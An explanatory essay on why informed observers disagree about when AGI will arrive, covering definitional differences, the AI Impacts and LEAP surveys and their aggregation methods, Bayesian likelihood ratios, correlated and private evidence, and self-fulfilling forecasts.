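# Why informed people disagree about when AGI will arrive and whether current designs can reach it

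## What the disagreement is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build it, and people who follow the subject closely disagree about when, or whether, they will succeed. In November 2026, one well-known forecaster thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over all AI research during 2027. In spring 2026, the typical member of a large expert panel predicted AGI around 2050. A winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told audiences throughout the year that the kind of system now on sale will never reach AGI.

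Ignorance of the field explains little of this spread. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for example, work together at a small forecasting group and share a mathematical model of AI progress. Yet in January 2026, Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, while Lifland saw the same chance by the start of 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Their estimates had been about thirty years apart in 2021.

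"Informed observer" is a loose term for the people on all sides of this disagreement. AI researchers know how the systems work and where they fail. Company insiders see models and internal measurements before anyone else, and their income often depends on the outcome. Professional forecasters usually know less about machine learning but have practice in putting numbers on uncertain events. The best of them, called superforecasters, have a proven record on short-term questions. Economists study how fast businesses adopt a technology and what limits growth, while philosophers study what evidence supports and how much to defer to people who disagree. Many people fit more than one description. Kokotajlo, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner above, is a professor at New York University and also chairs a startup that has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative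 to today's systems, so skeptics of those systems can have a stake in the answer too.

### How companies build current systems

Nearly every system in this dispute is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that uses many billions of adjustable numbers to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the network, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts problems, a checking program or another model grades the attempts, and further adjustment makes the kind of output that scored well more frequent. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that developers first got such "reasoning models" working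 on high-school mathematics and simple coding and then found them useful in many other fields. Developers can also use more computing power on a single question by letting the model generate a long chain of working before it answers (test-time compute). And they can turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in software that supplies tools, files and repeated turns, so that it carries out a task from start to finish. Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), credits progress to these four techniques and reports that all of them are still producing gains.

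### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about "AGI timelines" often combine three disagreements: when AGI will arrive, how likely a given kind of system is to reach AGI if extended in ways its builders foresee (its "design prospects"), and how fast the world will change afterwards. Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than one might expect.

People who think today's AI designs fall short of AGI can still expect it soon. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and leads the development of its Gemini models, said that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had listed him among the company chiefs who expected AGI within five years. The two statements are compatible if the missing pieces arrive quickly. Patel combines the same views in a more extreme form. He says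 that current AIs are worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems (famous open problems in mathematics) but cannot edit his videos. He still expects superintelligence, AI better than humans at everything, by 2030. He thinks AI will become very good at some narrow tasks, including AI research, and that automated research would then supply what present systems lack, so their flaws would not delay AGI by much.

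LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the results of actions, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026). His company is working on "world models", systems that take the present state of the world and an imagined action and predict the state that would follow. In his view, the question of design comes before the question of timing, and a date for AGI depends on research that has yet to succeed.

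Sarma and colleagues distinguish two parts of the speed of change after AGI: takeoff, how quickly AI capability grows, and diffusion, how quickly firms and institutions put that capability to use. A person can expect a fast takeoff and still expect hospitals and law firms to change slowly over the following decade. Much of the recent disagreement about speed concerns takeoff, particularly the software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research by orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed stock of computing hardware. Naam (2026) makes the sceptic's case against it in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. The possibility of such a loop also makes the three questions harder to separate, because it could begin before AGI exists. An AI that was superhuman at AI research but mediocre at everything else might start it, in which case how fast someone expects takeoff to be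 would affect when they expect AGI to arrive.

People use the word "timeline" for the time until different events, any two of which could be years apart. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists half a dozen, including the arrival of an AI with some particular capability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer alter the course of events.

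### A timeline is a distribution

A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone who thinks it is about as likely as not to rain tomorrow has a 50% credence in rain. A timeline is a set of credences, one for each year in which AGI might arrive and one for "never". People usually summarize a timeline by its median, the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, but this leaves out much of the information in the full set.

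Suppose that Ana and Ben both give 2040 as their median date for AGI. Ana gives it a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 98% chance by 2060, while Ben gives it 25% and 60%. A government deciding whether it needs an emergency plan before 2030 would face a risk five times higher on Ben's forecast than on Ana's. A pension fund deciding whether to prepare for a world without AGI in 2060 would put the chance of that world at 2% if it followed Ana and 40% if it followed Ben. If 2040 passed without AGI, and they had learned nothing else, Ana would give it a 96% chance of arriving in the next twenty years (48 of her remaining 50 percentage points), and Ben would give it 20% (10 of his remaining 50).

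Ben's spread-out view is natural for someone torn about current designs, because either they reach AGI soon or the field has to wait for a new idea. The chance of AGI by a given year is the average of the chance if current designs suffice and the chance if they don't, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose AGI by 2032 has a 60% chance if current designs suffice and a 10% chance if they don't. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely gets 35%. Someone who accepts the same figures but gives current designs only a 10% chance of sufficing gets 15%. These two people agree about the pace of research in each case, and their forecasts differ only because they disagree about whether current designs suffice.

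Readers can also confuse a forecast's median with its mode, the single most likely year. The median tends to be later than the mode because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts AI overtaking its human developers in 2027. That was their modal year, and they afterwards added a note that their medians were later. When the same group released a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported that the forecasters had pushed their forecasts back. They had, but by less than that comparison suggested. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 when the scenario came out and the end of 2030 in January 2026.

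### Who expected what in late 2026

The widest sample of opinion comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records, and it asked them its AGI question in April and May 2026. The individual forecasts in the table below are more recent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of Kokotajlo's group. Kokotajlo also debated timelines with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). LeCun gave his in an April lecture, recorded in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown,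 Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

| Who | Milestone | View | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, median expert | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, April–May |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development | Lifland and colleagues, 10 November |
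| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040, with 10–20% on a software-only singularity within three years | Patel, 27 November |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence: AI much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three within a year, if development does not slow | Patel, 16 November |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | Expects it by 2030 | Patel, 24 November |
| Yann LeCun | Human-level intelligence | LLMs will not reach it; within five years, at best, a promising path towards it | Brown University, April |

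The gap between the top row and the next is partly due to timing, because the panel answered in spring. As late as mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as only slightly shorter than before, and Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group had moved to 2027. Nobody knows how far a panel polled in December would have moved. The forecasts of Christiano and of Kokotajlo's group are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, so someone who agrees with them about the technology but expects governments or companies to intervene should give later dates.

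The panel's headline year of 2050 can make AGI seem closer than its forecasts imply, because it assumes the milestone is reached this century, which the median expert rates as 80% likely. On that assumption, the panel's chances are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80%, as though all the medians came from one person, gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. That person would therefore reach a 50% chance of AGI sometime in the later 2050s. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

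Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree after these corrections, even though they spoke in the same week and about the same three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion in that period above 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10–20%.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from people's priors, meaning the credence they hold before considering a given piece of evidence. LeCun revealed part of his at Brown when he said that in seventy years of AI the problem had always turned out harder than researchers thought. Someone who starts from that history will need more than one good year of results to change their mind. Lifland started from a similar position. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he discounted short timelines because he thought the field of AI safety tends to attract people who already hold them. By the following year he had conceded that he badly underestimated progress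 on two standard tests.

The rest of the disagreement comes from people having different cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. Erdil told Patel that his main difference with Kokotajlo was over belief in the software-only singularity. LeCun's crux appears to be whether a system trained mainly on text can ever foresee the consequences of acting in the physical world, and a measured speed-up in AI research would hardly help answer that. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the same complaint about the evidence that changed so many forecasts in November. That evidence concerned the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an automated researcher to an AI that is good at everything else.

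## Different definitions give different dates

Two people can give dates for AGI twenty years apart and still expect the same future. Suppose Carla and Dev both think that AI will do most office work by 2030 and that robots will handle plumbing and surgery by 2050. Carla uses "AGI" for the office work and says 2030. Dev uses it only for machines that can do everything and says 2050. Their disagreement is verbal, and would be substantive only if they expected different events.

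Two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can check whether they disagree only about the definition. Without using the word "AGI" or any synonym, each can list what they expect AI to be able to do and by what date. If the lists match, they disagree only about what the word means. More often, some entries match and others don't, and their real disagreement is about the entries that differ.

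This test removes part of the conflict between the forecasts made in 2026. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while the median expert on the LEAP panel expects AGI in 2050. Both forecasts could come true, because an AI could replace every researcher at an AI company and still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer. But the two groups probably also disagree about how long such an AI would need to master tax law, which is a question of fact rather than definition.

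The words used in place of "AGI" can be ambiguous too. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks AI researchers when they expect certain milestones, each described in a sentence or two. Two of the descriptions seem to refer to almost the same event, but the dates researchers give for them are most of a century apart.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 round. The survey team contacted people who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, reaching 18,459 working email addresses, and offered $50 or an equivalent donation for taking part. The team kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on the subject. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) replied.

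Respondents were asked when two milestones would be reached. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, "full automation of labor", is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation by the same standard. For both, respondents were told to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

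An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. Taken literally, the answers imply that machines will outdo people at every task 69 years before they can do every occupation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected AI to be better at everything, including AI research, while the world stayed normal for generations.

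Chance differences between the people who answered cannot explain a gap this large. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, 1,714 people answered the tasks question and 774 the occupations question, and the same gap of more than sixty years had appeared in 2016 and 2022. The statistical analysis did not create the gap either, because a large gap also appears in the raw answers, tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations.

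Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two forecasts differ, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the occupations question may have allowed for wars and other disasters. In Adamczewski's rerun of the published method, the occupations forecast reaches only 20% in 2051, by which time the tasks forecast has passed 50%. Expected disasters could explain the whole drop from 50% to 20% only if respondents gave them about a 60% chance of halting progress by the middle of the century.

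Respondents put the 50% date for wiring a new house, which is physical work, 17 years away, around 2040. They may have thought more about physical work when asked about "occupations" than when asked about "tasks", but that would explain the 2116 date for full automation only if they expected other trades to be far harder to automate than wiring a house.

Respondents may also have read the occupations question as asking when firms will replace their workers. The instruction rules out that reading, but it is an easy mistake to make. Sarma and colleagues, who review AGI forecasts professionally, describe the question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, so a researcher hurrying through the survey could have read it that way too.

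The order of the questions probably matters as well. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will naturally give a late date for automating everything. People answering the tasks question had no such prompt, and they seem not to have searched for the hardest task on their own. The survey put a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, three years later than its date for every task, which includes mathematics. (AI has since solved such problems, more than two decades ahead of that forecast.) So respondents seem to have answered the tasks question from a general impression of AI progress, and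 the occupations question after thinking more deliberately about obstacles. The later date isn't necessarily more accurate, since people can overrate an obstacle once they have pictured it.

Another experiment within the survey tested two ways of asking for a forecast. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while the other half estimated the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. People with consistent beliefs should give the same forecast either way, but the 50% date for AI performing every task was 17 years away when respondents supplied years and 34 years away when they supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The widely cited 2047 date therefore combines two forecasts that differed because of how AI Impacts phrased the question.

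The wording of the question changed the forecast more than the news did. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Asking about occupations instead of tasks gave a date 69 years later. Comparing surveys from different years is still useful when the wording stays the same, because an error that affects both equally cancels out.

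These estimates are now out of date. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even those answers are about two years old, and Todd found that experts' forecasts since then have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

### How thousands of answers become one curve

AI Impacts read its dates from a curve that analysts built from respondents' answers. Each respondent supplied only three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. To combine answers given in different forms, the analysts turned each set of three points into a full curve showing the probability for every year, and then merged the curves. Adamczewski examined both steps.

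For the first step, AI Impacts used a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. Adjusting two numbers can make a curve pass through two points but usually not three, so the fitted curves for many respondents didn't match all their answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski instead used curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. This corrected the individual forecasts but hardly changed the combined one, since most of the original fits were acceptable.

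The merging step makes much more difference. AI Impacts took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose five people give automation by 2045 a chance of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. The two high answers pull up the mean, but the median would be the same if they were only 10%. Answers about occupations are similarly lopsided for 2040 and 2060, when most respondents give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. For distant years, most respondents are nearly certain of automation and a minority of doubters pull the mean down. Using the median instead of the mean therefore lowers the combined probability of automation for 2040 and 2060 and raises it for distant years.

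Adamczewski prefers the median. He also pools the tasks and occupations questions with equal weight, because he thinks they describe the same event. The table compares his result with his rerun of AI Impacts' method, which gives 2110 for occupations rather than the published 2116.

| Question | Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Mean, gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
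| Every occupation | Mean, gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, pooled | Median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

All three rows come from one survey, so people can quote it to argue that AI researchers expect an early arrival (2031 or 2047) or a late one (2110 or even 2843). In practice people quote the early dates. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for full automation. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations.

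Pooling would make such selective quotation harder, but if people understood the two questions differently, 2073 is an average of answers to different questions. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is more confident that any summary should show how much respondents disagree, because a single curve can hide it. For 2080 and 2100, answers to the occupations question cluster near zero and near certainty, so a figure in between represents hardly anyone's view.

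### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defined its milestone more tightly in its eighth wave, the survey of spring 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
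- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

In most respects this is easier than AI Impacts' "every task". The system can ignore physical work, fail at a tenth of each job's other tasks, and cost more than the people it outperforms, though those people are stronger competition. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after rapid progress. Its median expert still gave a later date, 2050 instead of 2047, and that date assumes the milestone arrives this century, which was rated 80% likely.

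This may be partly because the panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. The two projects also summarize opinion differently. AI Impacts averages probabilities, which gives weight to a confident minority, while the panel reports medians. Because 2047 and 2050 come from different questions and different methods of combining answers, the apparent agreement between the two groups is not evidence that either date is right.

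The panel's question ends by asking how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and in which year they will do so. A vote gives the question a clear way to resolve, since no instrument detects AGI. But the panellists may agree before or after AGI arrives. A panellist who expects a qualifying system in 2035, and then five years of argument about whether it really beats the best accountants, should answer 2040.

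The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, was criticised for how it reported an earlier question of this type. It had asked members what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the institute published it as though experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Critics, including a writer who uses the name titotal, objected that these are different quantities. A panellist who is sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" answers 23%, and so does one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. The average answer therefore doesn't show whether panellists expected a split in opinion or were unsure what would happen. According to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it accepted the point and rewrote the result as a forecast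 of what panellists would say.

This objection doesn't apply to the AGI question, which asks how likely a majority is. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but of a majority vote. The institute's summary states this correctly in the text, although a heading above it says that most experts expect "AGI" before 2100. A footnote defines AGI as a system that outperforms top humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no mention of cost. A reader who used this definition would think the panel had forecast a different milestone.

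The choice of milestone affects the dates as much within the panel as between surveys. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI will complete, at an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. A newspaper could report this as AI doing a full day's skilled work by 2030, and could report the same experts' date of 2050 as the year AI does skilled work in general.

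### Whether uneven abilities leave anything to date

A more radical objection is that AGI will have no arrival date. AI's abilities are uneven, so there is no clear answer to whether it is "as good as a human" overall. Patel's example was a model that can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos. By the time AI matches people at their last remaining strength, it will have been superhuman at most other things for years, so at no point will it be roughly human. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy without anyone needing to name the day they arrived.

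This objection does not defeat a definition that covers all tasks. However uneven AI's abilities are, each task either has a date on which AI first does it better than people or has no such date. The date for all tasks is the latest of these. Suppose there are ten kinds of work, and AI overtakes people at one of them each year from 2027 to 2035 and at the tenth in 2060. Then AI can do most kinds of work by 2032, 90% of them by 2035, and all of them by 2060. Each of these dates is definite, but people who agree on this whole timeline could still give any of them as the date of AGI.

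"All tasks" is easier to pin down than "most tasks". To say when AI can do most work, one must decide how to weigh the tasks, for example by hours or by wages, and different weights give different dates. "All" needs no weights, but the date then depends only on the hardest task, even if that task matters little. In the example, a government worried about unemployment would need to act well before 2035, and the 2060 date would be of little use to it. The objection therefore shows that the date may not be the one a person needs, not that AGI cannot have a date.

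The more uneven AI's abilities are, the more the choice between "most" and "all" matters. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. They found broad, steady improvement rather than sudden jumps in a few areas. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% by late summer 2025. If recent trends continue, they expect leading models to complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030.

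That is twenty years before the panel's date for AGI, but the two forecasts are compatible because Mertens and colleagues count work of "minimally sufficient quality", while the panel requires AI to beat a professional who outperforms nine colleagues out of ten. Their finding does suggest that the dates for different text-based tasks may be fairly close together. But they selected only tasks that a language model could attempt, so their sample leaves out the work most likely to come last, which AI would have to do to meet a definition of AGI that covers "all" work but not one that covers "most".

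### The disagreement that remains

People still disagree widely when they use the same definition. Among respondents to the 2023 survey who were asked the same question in the same form, the median chance of machines managing every task within 20 years was 30%. Adamczewski's table shows that 15% of these respondents put the chance at 4% or less, and another 15% put it at 75% or more. Few of them realised how far apart they were. When AI Impacts asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this date, only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

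These people may have understood "every task" differently, but forecasters also disagree on a question that does not depend on what anyone means by AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was, within the next few years, to make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%, although people might still measure progress differently.

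Forecasts of the same milestone also differ. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts fifteen forecasts of when AI will automate most cognitive labour, including those of Kokotajlo, Hassabis and Erdil, on a scale from 2026 to 2046.

People would still disagree if they shared a definition of AGI, largely about how fast AI research would move once AI does most of it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might one day improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

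## What makes a piece of evidence weak

People who agree on a definition of AGI have access to much the same evidence. Whether their forecasts converge as that evidence builds up depends on how strong it is, and strength has an exact meaning in probability theory.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind, however astonishing it is, because it was equally likely either way.

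To use the ratio, one first turns a credence into odds. A 20% credence is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and an 80% credence is odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Bayes' rule then gives the odds a person should hold after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) from the odds they held before (the prior odds):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Eve thinks there is a 20% chance that current designs will reach AGI, and Farid thinks there is an 80% chance. A new result comes out, and both consider it twice as likely if current designs will reach AGI as if they won't. Eve's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5, or 33%, and Farid's rise from 4 to 8, or 89%. The gap between them shrinks only from 60 percentage points to 56. A result they considered 100 times as likely would have almost ended their disagreement, moving Eve to 96% and Farid to over 99%.

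| Ratio each assigns | Eve | Farid | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| Both 2 | 33% | 89% | 56 |
| Both 100 | 96% | 99.75% | 4 |
| Eve 1/2, Farid 2 | 11% | 89% | 78 |

The same evidence can also widen the gap. Suppose a new model is far better than the last one at mathematics but no better at editing video. Farid thinks mathematical reasoning will carry over to other work, so he assigns the result a ratio of 2. Eve thinks current training improves only skills that a program can grade, which would explain this pattern, so she assigns the result a ratio of 1/2. Both reason correctly from what they already believe, and both become more confident.

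### A bet worth a factor of two

Forecasters rarely state their ratios, but Paul Christiano once did. In November 2021 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, were arguing about how AI progress would unfold and looked for a prediction on which they differed. They settled on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano worked out how much each result should count. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, the ratio would be 92 to 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

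Systems from OpenAI and Google reached the standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. He had written beforehand that such a result might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would take his odds from 1/3 to 2/3, again a ratio of 2.

So a result that Christiano and Yudkowsky had both thought unlikely, and that took more than three years to arrive, was about as strong as the evidence that left Eve and Farid 56 points apart. Even a factor of two may be too much. A commenter objected that observers should shift their trust by more like 5%, and Christiano largely agreed. He and Yudkowsky had each spent only a few hours on the question, so the result tested that brief thinking as well as their broader views of AI.

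### Why the ratios stay small

Doctors can measure the likelihood ratio of a medical test by running it on many people whose diagnosis they can confirm. If 90% of people with a disease test positive and 9% of people without it do, a positive result has a ratio of 10. Nobody can measure this ratio for evidence about AGI, because nobody has built AGI and so there are no successful designs to compare with failed ones. Forecasters have to use their own judgment to estimate how often a design that will lead to AGI would have solved famous mathematical problems by this stage, and how often one that won't would have.

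Evidence is weaker when its meaning is uncertain, because the uncertainty moves its likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose an AI proves a theorem and Eve finds two readings of this equally plausible. On the first, the proof had an 80% chance if current designs can reach AGI and an 8% chance if they can't, a ratio of 10. On the second, proving theorems is unrelated to whether they can, so the chance was 40% either way. Eve should average the chances, which gives 60% if they can and 24% if they can't, a ratio of 2.5.

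People with rival views also tend to expect the same things in the near term. One sceptic of the *AI 2027* scenario wrote in a LessWrong discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, that his technical expectations began to differ from it significantly only at the start of 2027. For him, progress that matched the scenario up to the end of 2026 would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time to be useful. Such overlap is expected, because anyone whose theory could not explain AI progress so far has had good reason to revise it.

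Economic data have the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues cite Danish research that found almost no effect of AI on the overall labour market up to early 2024. People who expect AI to spread slowly would predict that, but so would people who expect it to transform the economy, because a major technology can take decades to show up in productivity figures, as electricity in factories did.

Measurement error weakens the evidence further. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with a success rate of about 50%, by the end of the year. Her middle range was about 15 to 40 hours of human working time. Cotra (2026) then reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. She reasonably concluded that her forecast had been too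 low, since the model had come close to her range with ten months left in the year. But the interval covered her whole middle range, so the measurement could not distinguish a model at the bottom of that range from one at the top. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

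### Evidence with a shared cause

One combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios, but each piece should count only for what it adds to the others. Suppose AI scores jump on five benchmarks in one month, and each jump taken alone has a ratio of 2 in favour of current designs. Multiplying the five ratios gives 32, which would take Eve from 20% to 89%.

Now suppose all five jumps come from one new training technique, which had an 80% chance of working if current designs can reach AGI and a 40% chance if they can't. The first jump shows that the technique works, so it has a ratio of 2. The other four would then have followed under either hypothesis, so each has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is 2, and Eve should stop at 33%. If each of the other four added a little information, with a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would be about 2.9 and she would reach 42%.

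Forecasts can share causes in the same way. Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and so treat their common shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. But they later warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them into the same errors. The warning is more convincing, because traders in prediction markets can read the surveys and the models, and everyone involved watches the same few companies. Todd also found that nearly every group of forecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, which would be unlikely if their errors were independent.

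Even within a single forecast, agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods share data. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive and got answers from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods use data about one company, Anthropic. If those data overstate how much AI is speeding up research there, those methods will all give dates that are too early.

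### Private data

The companies that do AI research probably hold the best evidence about whether AI is speeding it up. Sarma and colleagues list internal productivity figures, records of code changes and analyses of the research process, all of which the companies keep private. Outsiders rely largely on what company researchers report, and those researchers have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

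A company's announcement can be much weaker evidence than the data behind it. Suppose an employee sees internal figures that are 20 times as likely if AI is greatly speeding up research as if it isn't, while an outsider hears only that the company has announced a large speed-up. The outsider thinks the company would announce this 90% of the time if it were true and 45% of the time if it weren't, which makes the announcement only twice as likely if the speed-up is real. If both initially gave the speed-up a 20% chance, the employee should now be at 83% and the outsider at 33%. Neither has made a mistake, and the employee can't resolve the disagreement without revealing the figures.

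Independent inspectors can only partly narrow this gap. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Readers therefore have to judge METR's reliability instead of the evidence. Access also doesn't guarantee agreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers, who had seen a private version of the report, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

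### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

Predictions about technology, unlike predictions of eclipses, can affect what they predict, because the people who build the technology may act on them. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a schedule that the semiconductor industry planned around. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore himself calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The law's long success is therefore partly evidence of how the industry coordinated, and weaker evidence that chips naturally tend to improve.

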